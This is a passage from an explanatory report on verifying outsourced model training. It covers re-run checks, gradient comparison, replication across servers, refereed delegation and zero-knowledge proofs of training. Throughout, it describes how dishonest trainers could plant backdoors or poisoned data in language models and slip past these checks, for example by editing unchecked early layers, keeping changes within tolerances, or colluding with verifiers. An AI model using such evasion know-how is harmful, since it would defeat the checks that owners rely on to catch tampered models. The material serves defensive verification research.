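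Badash and colleagues are developing a method that leaves the trainer's run unchanged. The verifier simulates the trainer's GPU on an ordinary processor, including the GPU's order of addition and rounding. In 100,000 random tests on small matrices, the simulation matched the real chips every time. So far it covers only matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Simulating a full training step would also require the details of operations such as attention.

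### Measuring the distance between weights

If exact matching isn't available, the simplest test measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. In the Proof-of-Learning scheme of 2021, the verifier re-runs an interval and accepts it if

‖W_rerun − W_trainer‖ ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights. To set γ, the verifier can run the same interval honestly on different machines and take the largest distance it finds.

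A single total distance doesn't show where the differences are. Suppose a model has 25 million weights and an honest re-run changes each by 0.0000001, giving a Euclidean distance of 0.0005. A trainer could produce the same distance by changing only 100 weights by 0.00005 each, 500 times the honest difference per weight.

The tolerance also has to grow with the interval. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer that exploited this to change a model's answers to chosen inputs. The table shows what share of the trainer's 100 attempts on each model succeeded against a weight-distance check. BERT-large and Qwen3-4B are language models, and ResNet-152 is an image classifier.

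| Steps per interval | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Shorter intervals helped on the language models, but on ResNet-152 most attempts succeeded even when the verifier checked one step at a time. An owner therefore can't choose a safe interval length from results on another model. Short intervals also require many checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's state takes 2.78 GB per step, more than 140 times as much as their rounding log.

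The optimiser can add to the drift. AdamW's first update moves even weights with tiny gradients by about the learning rate. If a rounding difference flips the sign of such a gradient, the two runs end up about twice the learning rate apart on that weight.

### Re-running only the last layers

Seddik and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Steps to make each check cheaper. It exploits the fact that a training step has two parts. The forward pass sends the batch through all the layers to get the model's answers, and the backward pass works back from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient. The check goes as follows:

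1. The trainer reports its new weights and the recipe for the step, including the batch, optimiser and seeds.
2. The verifier loads the previous checkpoint and freezes all but the last layer or layers.
3. It runs the declared batch through the whole model but computes gradients and updates only for the layers it hasn't frozen.
4. It measures the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's, and rejects the step if the distance exceeds a tolerance set from repeated honest runs.

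Verification was sometimes three times as fast as training, with the best result on Falcon3-1B. It is unlikely to get much faster, because a backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and skipping it entirely would still leave about a third of the work.

Seddik and colleagues tested how well the check detected poisoned examples the trainer had left out of its report. They measured the distance between the verifier's layers and a dishonest trainer's, then divided it by the same distance for an honest trainer. A ratio near 1 means the check can't detect the poison. When they compared only the output layer, the ratio rose clearly for Falcon3-1B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 once about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, it did not rise until half the batch was poisoned, although the model-refusal backdoor already worked 56% of the time with 10% poisoned.

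Including a few more layers made the check more sensitive, and it then detected lower poisoning rates in Llama. In Falcon3-1B, the additional layers held only 3.7% of the parameters. However, the results are ratios of distances, so they don't show how often a fixed tolerance would reject honest steps. Each batch held 16,384 tokens, or about 128 examples of the maximum length, so the lowest poisoning rate tested, 10%, means about 13 poisoned examples. One poisoned document in a pretraining batch of 1,024 is about 0.1%, a hundredth of that rate.

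The check works best on one step at a time. In the first step, freezing the early layers doesn't affect the gradient of the last ones, because the trainer and verifier start from the same weights. By the second step, the trainer's early layers have changed while the verifier's are still frozen, so the gradients can differ. In tests on Llama with up to four steps, detection got worse as the number of steps increased. The verifier therefore needs a checkpoint from just before each step it checks. Seddik and colleagues propose checking steps during training, which avoids storing all the checkpoints.

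Their method also requires identical hardware on both sides. With matching hardware, the verifier may be able to turn on deterministic mode and require the last layers to match exactly, which would reveal much smaller amounts of poison. The method is a poor fit for LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and usually leaves the output layer unchanged.

A more serious weakness for an owner worried about backdoors is that the verifier doesn't check the early layers. A trainer could compute the declared step honestly and then edit an early layer directly. The last layers would match, and the following steps would too, because the verifier starts them from the edited checkpoint. All the attacks in the paper used poisoned training data, so the experiments don't cover this case. The verifier could guard against it by sometimes re-running the entire step, provided the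 trainer can't predict when.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, the method of Su and colleagues, also re-runs an interval from its starting checkpoint, but it compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier computes one gradient at the weights it reached itself and another at the weights the trainer committed to, using the same batch for both. If the two sets of weights differ by a small amount δ, the gradients differ by approximately

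H · δ,

where H describes the curvature of the model's error, or how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. A change in a strongly curved direction gives a large gradient difference, and an equally big change in a flat direction gives a small one. The test therefore responds most to changes that matter for the training objective.

Su and colleagues set the tolerance from honest runs. They trained models for a short period, typically 100 steps, and repeated the steps on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For every weight they checked, they recorded the largest difference between the two gradients over all steps and GPUs. They then calculated 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th. They did the same for relative differences, dividing each difference by the size of the gradient.

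To check an interval, the verifier makes the same two lists from its own re-run and accepts only if every percentile is within its limit. A trainer can no longer hide a few large differences in a small total, because those differences raise the highest percentiles. Su and colleagues tripled the limits before using them against attackers, to leave room for variation in honest training.

Comparing all 24.9 million gradient values in the checked part of Qwen3-4B took 7.3 seconds per step. A random sample of 200,000 cut this to 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same percentiles. However, sampling can miss changes that affect very few values. If an alteration showed up in only 100 of the 24.9 million, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 45% of the time. The verifier can avoid this by comparing every value, which takes a few seconds per interval.

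### How often OVIG rejects honest work

Su and colleagues counted false rejections on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. They set the limits using the first 100 steps of each run, then tested the next 3,000 honest steps. Even without tripling the limits, the highest false rejection rate was 0.433%, or 13 steps out of 3,000. Honest differences are largest early in training, so limits set then are looser than necessary later on. This keeps false rejections low but also lets a dishonest trainer make larger changes without being caught.

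They then tested whether the tripled limits from one set-up work in another. Moving between three types of verifier GPU caused no false rejections in 1,000 intervals per combination. Changing the maximum input length or the range of layers being trained caused at most one. The dataset mattered more. Limits set on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, though limits set on Alpaca rejected none on the mathematics problems.

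These rates apply to single intervals, so an honest trainer's risk of rejection rises with the number of checks. If the verifier checks 25 intervals and rejects the run when any of them fails, it will reject about 24% of honest runs at a rate of 1.1%, assuming the errors are independent. Setting new limits for each job is therefore worth the small amount of honest training it requires. The trainer must not set them, since it would benefit from limits that are too loose.

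### How the methods compare against one attack

OVIG easily recognised crude departures from the declared training. Su and colleagues had a simulated trainer skip a tenth of the batch, reuse an old gradient, compute in lower precision or change part of the input. The verifier caught every altered interval it re-ran. With one-step intervals, changing a single token of the input to Qwen3-4B produced differences typically about 700 times the limit. Ordinary data poisoning changes more than one token, so this suggests that the verifier would detect it.

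The test is harder when the trainer knows the check and keeps its changes just small enough to pass. The next table shows how often one targeted manipulation of Qwen3-4B succeeded under different checks.

| Check | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorisation test on 10-step segments | 86% |
| Comparison with six honest servers | 64% |
| Weight distance, one-step intervals | 0% |
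| OVIG, one-step intervals | 0% |

The memorisation test, which Choi and colleagues designed to verify what data a trainer used, made no difference. Comparing the model's behaviour with that of models from other servers helped only a little. Both checks test what a model has learned, whereas weight distance and OVIG compare the outcome of the computation itself. OVIG was also stricter than weight distance, since the strongest manipulation it accepted was about 100 times weaker. The gap widened with longer intervals, and at 2,000 steps the attack succeeded every time against weight distance and never against OVIG. The rate against weight distance was higher than the 86% reached with no check, possibly because the attack was longer.

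In OVIG's main test on Qwen3-4B, the median push towards the wrong answer was about one seventy-thousandth of what the attack needed. The attack lasted 100 steps, so a trainer would need about seven million steps at that median strength, even if the pushes simply added up.

The comparison still favours OVIG in some ways. Su and colleagues designed it, and they tested simplified versions of the other methods. The memorisation test, for instance, was meant for much longer stretches of training. The 0% also applies only to the attacks they tried and to intervals that the verifier re-ran.

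Su and colleagues limit their claims to alterations that show up in the gradient. This may leave a gap for backdoors, which are meant to have almost no effect on ordinary inputs. A direct edit to the weights might barely change the gradient on a clean batch, and they did not test such edits. The trainer also knows which batch the verifier will use, because the owner publishes the data order in advance. The verifier could instead draw that batch at random after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints. It could also add a weight-distance limit to the gradient test with little extra work, since it already has both sets of weights.

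## Using other servers as checkers, and what happens if they are not independent

All the comparisons described so far need a verifier whose hardware can re-run a training step. An owner who outsourced the run for lack of hardware has to hire other providers to do this, and may have no more reason to trust them than to trust the trainer. The providers' answers help only if they are not all wrong at once.

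Software testers use a similar approach called *differential testing*, in which they give the same input to several programs that should behave alike and look for one whose output differs. Jia and colleagues' method, RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect"), adapts this to backdoors by comparing cloud providers that carry out the same stretch of training.

### How RTTD works

The trainer carries out the whole run in intervals of k steps and returns the weights after each one. The owner picks m intervals at random to repeat on other servers. For each of them:

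1. The owner sends the starting weights, data and instructions to n − 1 other servers, so n servers train from the same point.
2. Each server returns its model after k steps.
3. The owner measures how differently each pair of models behaves.
4. It finds the tightest cluster among these distances, which should come from pairs of honest servers.
5. It tests whether the trainer's distances to the other models fit that cluster.

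The method relies on honest servers training on the same task, which keeps their models similar. Each dishonest server also trains its model on a different backdoor, so its model should differ from the honest servers' models and from those of other dishonest servers.

Suppose there are 16 servers and the owner assumes that at least half are honest. The 16 models form 120 pairs, and at least 28 of these join two honest servers. The owner sorts the 120 distances and chooses the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance. An honest trainer has at least seven honest peers, so seven of its 15 distances should look like those 28 values. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets and gives a p-value, the chance of a mismatch at least this large if both sets came from the same source. If the p-value is below 0.01, the owner judges the trainer dishonest.

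Jia and colleagues gave each server a different random seed, so even honest servers returned different weights. They compared the models' behaviour with a measure called Zest. It hides random parts of reference images, records how each model's answers change, and fits a simple linear model that describes which parts mattered. Zest measures the distance between two models as the distance between these descriptions. Comparing weights directly worked less well because a dishonest server could use a low learning rate to keep its weights close to the starting point.

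### How well it worked

The main experiment used eight honest servers and eight dishonest servers that each used a different backdoor attack. Across 15 variations of the training set-up, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%). Its one error was rejecting an honest server early in training, when honest models still vary a lot. With 120 honest servers and a threshold of 0.01, about one false rejection is expected by chance. Every dishonest server had a p-value below 0.001, even though Jia and colleagues had weakened some of the attacks until they succeeded only slightly more often than random guessing.

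A simulated attacker also tried to evade the check by training a clean model alongside the backdoored one and pushing the backdoored model to match the clean model's answers on partly hidden images. The Zest distances shrank but stayed outside the honest range, even when the attacker knew which reference images the owner would use. The result may not carry over to subtler tampering, because most of the targeted manipulations by Su and colleagues got past a simplified version of the check.

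RTTD depends on honest models staying close together. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, honest models drifted so far apart that the method could no longer reliably find their cluster. A second limitation is that Zest works only for classifiers. RTTD correctly judged all five servers in a test with a language model that sorts news articles, but Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text.

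The number of servers matters too. To judge servers correctly more than 95% of the time, RTTD needed about six honest ones, whether there were eight servers in total or 22. The statistical test explains much of this. With three honest servers, the cluster contains three distances, and the owner compares it with two of the trainer's. Even if the two sets don't overlap at all, the smallest possible p-value is

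2 / C(5, 2) = 2/10 = 0.2,

so the test can never reject anyone at the 0.01 level. With four honest servers the minimum is 2/84, or 2.4%, which is still too high. With five it falls to 0.2%, and with six to about 0.01%. For small groups, Jia and colleagues replaced the test with a simpler search for outliers, which made no errors with five servers. However, they chose its threshold from their own results and don't claim that it would suit other settings.

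### What the extra servers cost

For a single altered step, the chance of detection is again the share of the run that is repeated, here mk/T for a run of T steps. The other servers carry out mk(n − 1) extra steps. In the earlier example of 45 intervals of 2,000 steps, repeating nine intervals on three servers gives:

detection probability = 9 × 2,000 / 90,000 = 20%

extra computation = 9 × 2,000 × 2 = 36,000 steps, or 40% of the run.

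A verifier that re-ran the same nine intervals itself would add only 20%. The 40% is also optimistic, because three servers are too few for RTTD's usual test. Jia and colleagues suggest giving each server the same job several times to produce enough models. If each of the three servers runs the job five times, the owner has 15 models to compare, but the extra computation rises to 280% of the run. Using eight separate servers, six of them honest, would add 140%. The detection probability is 20% in every case, because additional servers make the verdict on a repeated interval more reliable but don't check more of the run.

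Much of this expense comes from letting honest servers produce different models. If the owner fixes the seeds and data order and requires exactly repeatable arithmetic, two honest servers return identical weights, so the owner needs only one extra server for comparison. If their weights differ, the owner then has to find out which of the two is wrong.

### When dishonest servers work together

RTTD assumes that dishonest servers neither cooperate nor use the same backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested RTTD without this assumption. They simulated three servers that each did the same job five times, with one dishonest server returning the same backdoored model every time. RTTD still detected the dishonest server, because a majority of the models the owner received (ten of 15) came from honest servers.

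Jia and colleagues warn of many errors if backdoored models equal or outnumber honest ones. In the example of eight honest and eight dishonest servers, if all the dishonest servers return the same model, the 28 distances between their copies are all zero. No cluster can be tighter, so RTTD would identify the colluding servers as the honest group, accept a dishonest trainer and reject an honest one. The owner could throw out exact duplicates, since servers with different seeds should never return them, but colluding servers could respond by training the same backdoor with different seeds.

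A single accomplice can also defeat the check by warning the trainer. In RTTD, the owner sends an interval to the other servers when the trainer starts on it, so an accomplice among them could tell the trainer that the interval is being repeated. The trainer would then follow the instructions for that interval and plant its backdoor in one that nobody is repeating. The collusion test did not cover such warnings. The owner can prevent them by waiting until the trainer has returned the interval's final weights before deciding whether to repeat it.

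### Relying on an honest majority

A majority vote still works when dishonest verifiers coordinate, provided they remain a minority. OVIG, by Su and colleagues, uses such a vote. A committee with an odd number of members re-runs the selected intervals, and its security claims don't cover a corrupt majority. The committee also verifies that the tolerance comes from honest measurements, so a corrupt majority could both approve a loose tolerance and accept altered steps that fit within it.

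Suppose an owner hires five verifiers and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With 11 verifiers, the chance of a corrupt majority falls to 0.03%.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the answers of models that run on other people's machines, makes the same kind of calculation. It assumes each verifier is dishonest with a fixed probability, independently of the others, but allows dishonest verifiers to collude once the system has selected them. The independence assumption therefore applies only to how verifiers become corrupt.

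### Relying on one honest verifier

If honest servers always get exactly the same result, the owner doesn't need most of the servers to be honest. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) described *refereed delegation*, in which a client gives the same computation to two or more servers and obtains the correct answer as long as at least one is honest, without knowing which one. Their later paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tests on live cloud servers.

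Suppose two servers carry out the same million-step training run and return different models. They started from the same weights, so their results must first diverge at some step. To find it, a referee with little computing power, such as the owner, starts by asking both servers for the fingerprint of their weights after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the divergence is in the second half of the run; if not, it is in the first. Halving the range in this way about 20 times narrows the dispute to one step. The servers' weights match before that step, so the referee can repeat it from those weights and see whose result is correct.

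Even one training step of a large model may be too much computation for the referee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore narrows the dispute, in two phases, to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The paper comes mostly from researchers at Gensyn, a company building a network for renting out computing power.

To find the first step where the servers disagree, each server sends the referee fingerprints of a series of checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. The servers then re-run the interval leading up to that checkpoint, save checkpoints closer together and send a new series. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough to find one step in a million. The servers repeat less than 1.1% of the run in total, because each round covers a much shorter stretch than the last. With 20 checkpoints per round, they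 repeat just under 6% but need less storage.

To find the operation, each server lists every operation in the disputed step, including those that compute gradients and update the weights. For each one it gives the type of operation and the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The servers' earlier checkpoint fingerprints are the roots of Merkle trees built from these lists, so neither can change its account at this stage. The referee finds the first entry that differs and handles it according to the kind of difference:

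- If the servers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the owner's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. A doctored batch, for example, won't match the owner's dataset.
- If they agree on the operation and inputs but not the output, the referee repeats that operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The procedure also protects honest trainers from false accusations. In a similar scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor who challenges a trainer has to identify the disputed step, and a judge can penalise either side. A trainer who does not reveal a fingerprint in time fails the audit.

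If the second server is honest and repeats the entire run, it exposes even a single altered step. An owner who wants to catch a change that small has to pay for almost a full second run anyway, and refereed delegation lets the owner buy that run from an untrusted provider. Having the second server repeat only some intervals would save money, but like any sampling, it could miss changes in the intervals it skips.

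The owner pays for at least two complete runs, plus the overhead of exact repeatability. Arun and colleagues got matching results with an early version of RepOps, the fixed-order library that Donaghy and colleagues also used. The library added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, so two such runs would cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run. On a smaller T4 GPU, the overhead was 374%. The tests used only Nvidia chips, with one GPU per run.

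If honest servers can get slightly different results, the referee needs a tolerance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure for checking a model's answers. It uses tolerances to narrow the dispute to one operation, then compares the result with a theoretical limit on rounding error. That limit is loose enough that up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model succeeded. Tolerances measured on real hardware were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and stopped all the attacks tested, but applying them requires a committee with an honest majority. Even with exact arithmetic, the owner may have to trust a group if it doesn't act as referee itself. According to Gensyn's *Verde* announcement, the referee could be a "jury of verifiers".

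Verde also fails if none of the servers the owner hired is honest. If they return different models, Verde exposes all but one of the servers and accepts the remaining one's wrong result. If they all return the same backdoored model, Verde finds no disagreement and accepts it.

### How a common cause changes the odds

Suppose that something corrupts all the verifiers at once 5% of the time, and that the rest of the time each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. A majority of the five verifiers is then corrupt with probability

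0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8%, compared with 0.9% if they are independent. Part of the increase comes from the verifiers being less trustworthy individually, since each is now corrupt 14.5% of the time. But even if the independent risk were lower, so that each verifier was still corrupt only 10% of the time overall, the chance of a corrupt majority would be 5.1%.

The table gives the chance that the verifiers are too corrupt for each rule to work.

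| Rule | Independent verifiers | With the 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority among 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| Honest majority among 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| At least one honest among 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| At least one honest among 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If verifiers are independent, needing only one honest member out of five is far safer than needing three. A shared cause that corrupts all of them removes almost all of that advantage, and hiring more verifiers can't reduce the risk of a corrupt committee below 5%. It also lowers the chance that sampling will expose a backdoor. If the selected intervals have a 95% chance of including an altered step, but the committee has a 5.8% chance of being corrupt and hiding what it finds, the chance of detection is about 89%.

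The 10% and 5% are illustrative, and an owner has little evidence for estimating either. Agreement among verifiers doesn't help, because both honest and colluding verifiers agree with one another. But the owner can look for things its verifiers share.

### What supposedly separate verifiers may share

Two providers with different names may rent their machines from the same company, and anyone who controls that company's systems could tamper with both. Arun and colleagues give a shared data centre as an example of how servers that don't collude could still fail together, and call for a wide range of providers.

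**One operator behind many accounts.** In an open network, anyone may be able to register as several verifiers, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose one firm secretly runs 40% of the accounts in a large network. If the owner draws five verifiers at random, the firm will control a majority about 32% of the time but all five only 1% of the time. Needing only one honest verifier is therefore safer here than needing an honest majority, because the firm controls only part of the network.

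Identity checks can limit this attack, but they make everyone depend on whoever issues the identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes such a system for hospitals and similar participants that train a model together. Its security analysis assumes that the issuer is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

If every verifier uses the same library, a planted change in that library could produce the same altered result everywhere. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check individual steps of their 80,957-step run. The auditors can use chips from different makers, but they all rely on the same library, RepOps. A separately written program that followed the same rounding rules would reduce their dependence on it.

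If verifiers use the same type of chip, a hardware flaw or malicious low-level software could affect all of them. Jia and colleagues exclude backdoors in the software and hardware beneath the training program from their analysis. Using different chips reduces this risk, but exactly matching the trainer's results then takes more computation. Deterministic mode adds the least computation but leaves the trainer and verifier sharing the most hardware and software.

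A verifier has a reason to overlook problems if it gets most of its business from the trainer or has the same parent company. Xia and colleagues let the owner appoint someone else as auditor, but their security analysis doesn't cover collusion between that auditor and the trainer. An owner can choose and pay the verifiers itself, and can ask who owns them and where their machines are.

If the run is exactly repeatable on different hardware, an owner with a modest machine can also re-run a few randomly chosen intervals that the hired verifiers have already approved. A mismatch would show that the verifiers had approved an altered interval, even if they had all done so for the same reason. This may be slow for a large model, but the owner doesn't need to hire anyone to do it.

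## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Re-running a training step takes hardware that the owner may not have, and hiring other servers to do it means trusting that they aren't all corrupt. A *proof of training* removes the need for either. The trainer produces a file that it could not feasibly have made unless the declared computation gives the declared result, and the owner checks the file without repeating the training. Another option is trusted hardware, where the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. Producing a proof takes enormous computing power. Trusted hardware runs at closer to normal speed, but the owner has to trust its manufacturer, whereas a proof requires no trust in any company.

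### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and checking a product can take much less work than computing it. The simplest method is Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the trainer has to multiply these two matrices, written row by row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is C = [19 22; 43 50], but the trainer reports 51 in place of 50. After receiving the result, the owner picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and computes

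B·r = (28, 38), then A·(B·r) = (104, 236).

It also multiplies the reported product by r, which gives (104, 239). The two answers differ, so the reported product is wrong.

The trainer would have gone undetected only if the second number in r had been 0, because that number multiplies the error. In practice, the owner works modulo a large prime p and draws each number in r at random from p possible values. If a row of the reported product contains an error, only one value of the number multiplying that error can hide it, whatever the other numbers in r are. A wrong product therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/p, even if only one entry is wrong. For a typical 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion.

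Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². For n = 16,384, the check needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

Freivalds' algorithm needs exact arithmetic. It rejects honest floating-point results because computing A·(B·r) and C·r involves adding numbers in different orders, which produces different rounding errors (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Most proof systems avoid this problem by converting the model to whole numbers. The owner then has to accept the model trained in whole numbers, because the proof doesn't cover a separate floating-point version.

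Newer theoretical work allows for rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a verifier can check a long chain of additions and multiplications even if both sides round. The protocol always accepts a result within a small distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. Errors between the two limits may pass, which again leaves a tolerance that a dishonest trainer could exploit.

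### From a training step to a short proof

A proof of training has to cover the whole step, including the gradients and the weight update. It works roughly as follows:

1. The trainer commits to the weights before and after the step, the batch, and the intermediate values that the proof needs.
2. Both sides describe the step as a set of equations that these values must satisfy.
3. The trainer proves that the committed values satisfy every equation.
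4. The owner checks the proof and compares the commitments with its own dataset and specification.

Additions and multiplications are already equations. Other operations need some rewriting. A ReLU unit, for instance, turns negative values into zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer split each input z into its size m and a sign s, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The equations are then

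z = m · (2s − 1) and output = m · s.

For z = −3, the trainer supplies m = 3 and s = 0, so the output is 0. The proof must also show that m isn't negative and that s is 0 or 1. Otherwise, the trainer could choose values that satisfy the equations but give the wrong output. For more complicated functions, many systems use a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the trainer proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

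A large matrix product gives rise to equations with an enormous number of terms. The *sumcheck* protocol lets the owner check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 1, 4, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 14. The formula

f(x, y) = 1 + x + 3y + 2xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1, but it also has values everywhere else. The check takes one round per variable:

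- The trainer adds up the formula over y and sends the result, 5 + 4x. The owner checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 14, then picks a random x, say 3. The line's value there is 17.
- The trainer sends f(3, y) = 4 + 9y. The owner checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 17, then picks a random y, say 5. The value there is 49.
- The trainer opens its commitment to show that f(3, 5) is 49.

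A trainer who claimed 15 would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the owner happens to pick that point, the trainer must defend another false claim in the next round. The last false claim contradicts the commitment. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In most systems the trainer computes the random choices by hashing its earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check.

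To cover a whole run, the proofs must be linked by matching commitments, as re-run intervals are. The owner can check a separate proof for each step, but a long run would need a great many. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with *recursion*, in which each new proof also shows that the proof for all the earlier steps was valid. The owner checks only the latest proof, which is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

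### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is *sound* if a dishonest trainer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. That chance is the *soundness error*. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, bound it for their system by

(m · d)/|F| + C/|F| + ε,

where m is the number of sumcheck rounds, d the highest degree of the polynomials involved, C the number of values looked up in tables, and |F| the number of values that the arithmetic allows, about 2^254. The last term, ε, is the chance that the trainer can open a commitment to two different values. With a trillion table look-ups, the middle term is still less than 10^−64. A mistake in the software, or in the equations themselves, is a much more realistic danger.

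Soundness error is separate from the chance that sampling misses an altered step. In the formula (1 − bf)^d, a proof brings b, the chance of recognising an altered step once it is checked, very close to 1, but does not change f, the share of steps checked. If the trainer proves every operation in every step, f is 1 and no sampling risk remains. If it proves 1% of the steps, a single altered step has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

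A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, a simulator that doesn't know the secret values could produce messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. An owner who supplied the data and will receive the weights may have little need for this property. But a hospital could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a regulator or a partner without showing them patient records. Unlike a report from a hired verifier, the proof doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

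### Proving every step

The table shows how long existing systems take to prove one training step. The hardware and models differ, so the times can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Training step | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters, batch of 64 | under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 22 minutes |
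| zkLoRA, later renamed VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning, 13 billion parameters, one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds for commitments |
| VFT | LoRA fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |

Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system is called Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for it of about 15 minutes per step. Kaizen takes longer than zkDL partly because it was tested on VGG-11, which applies each weight at many positions in an image and so does more arithmetic per parameter. zkDL also saves time by stacking similar equations from different layers and steps and proving them together.

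The VFT figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) that doesn't give the model's size. VFT used two to four 80 GB GPUs. It can combine its proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the run.

LoRA fine-tuning made proofs feasible for large models because the original weights stay fixed, but Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a zkLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training for 10,000 steps would take about 42 minutes. Proving those steps at 249 seconds each would take 29 days on one A100 GPU, or 93 days if the trainer made new commitments at the measured speed every time. The trainer can prove different steps on different machines once it has the checkpoints, but the owner still pays for the computing.

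Checking a proof isn't always faster than repeating the step. Liao and colleagues needed 3.7 seconds to verify a step for a model with 13 billion parameters, whereas the thousandfold estimate implies that the step took about a quarter of a second. With a batch of one example, the proof doesn't save the owner time, but it avoids relying on other people's hardware and allows a check that hides the data. Larger batches should favour the proof, because checking time grows more slowly than the computation.

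Generating proofs takes a lot of computation and memory. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The trainer also has to process every intermediate value again. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and it fitted on an 80 GB chip only because it handled one layer at a time.

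The system by Liang and colleagues proves a finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long it had been trained. This process stops the trainer from tuning the model to a known test or lying about the result. But a backdoored model can still score well on inputs without the trigger, so the proof offers no more protection against backdoors than the test does.

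### A proposal for the largest runs

No existing system comes close to proving the pretraining of a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate by Baker and co-workers that such a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own design, published in June 2026, has a target overhead of 2% to 10% on a model with 405 billion parameters. They designed it mainly for governments that want to enforce limits on training and have not built it.

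Before training, the trainer commits to the specification, the starting weights and the dataset. An auditor then picks a random batch, and the trainer proves one training step on it to show that its machines can run the declared procedure. During training, the trainer's GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the roots in a sequence it can't later change.

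The trainer could still invent a consistent record while its machines did something else. A device on the network makes this harder by fingerprinting the messages between machines. The auditor can install its own passive device or, with weaker security, rely on network cards that sign their measurements. Because the training is deterministic, rerunning a step must reproduce the messages that were fingerprinted.

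This network check matters more to a government, which may need to know what else the machines were doing, than to an owner worried about backdoors. The owner needs to know that the declared steps lead from its starting weights to the delivered model, and it doesn't matter which machines computed them.

Once the trainer can no longer change the record, the auditor selects steps and positions to check. The trainer repeats the selected computation on its GPUs, then proves that the sampled values match the earlier commitments and follow from their inputs. The proof runs in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs a program and proves it ran correctly. Such machines are slow at general arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues used one for their dropout proofs, even proofs for layers with at most 2,048 values took seconds or tens of seconds. The new design adds built-in circuits for floating-point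 multiplication and addition, including rounding, so the proof would cover the arithmetic the GPU actually performed.

| Part of the training overhead | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Fingerprinting intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | under 0.1% | Estimated |

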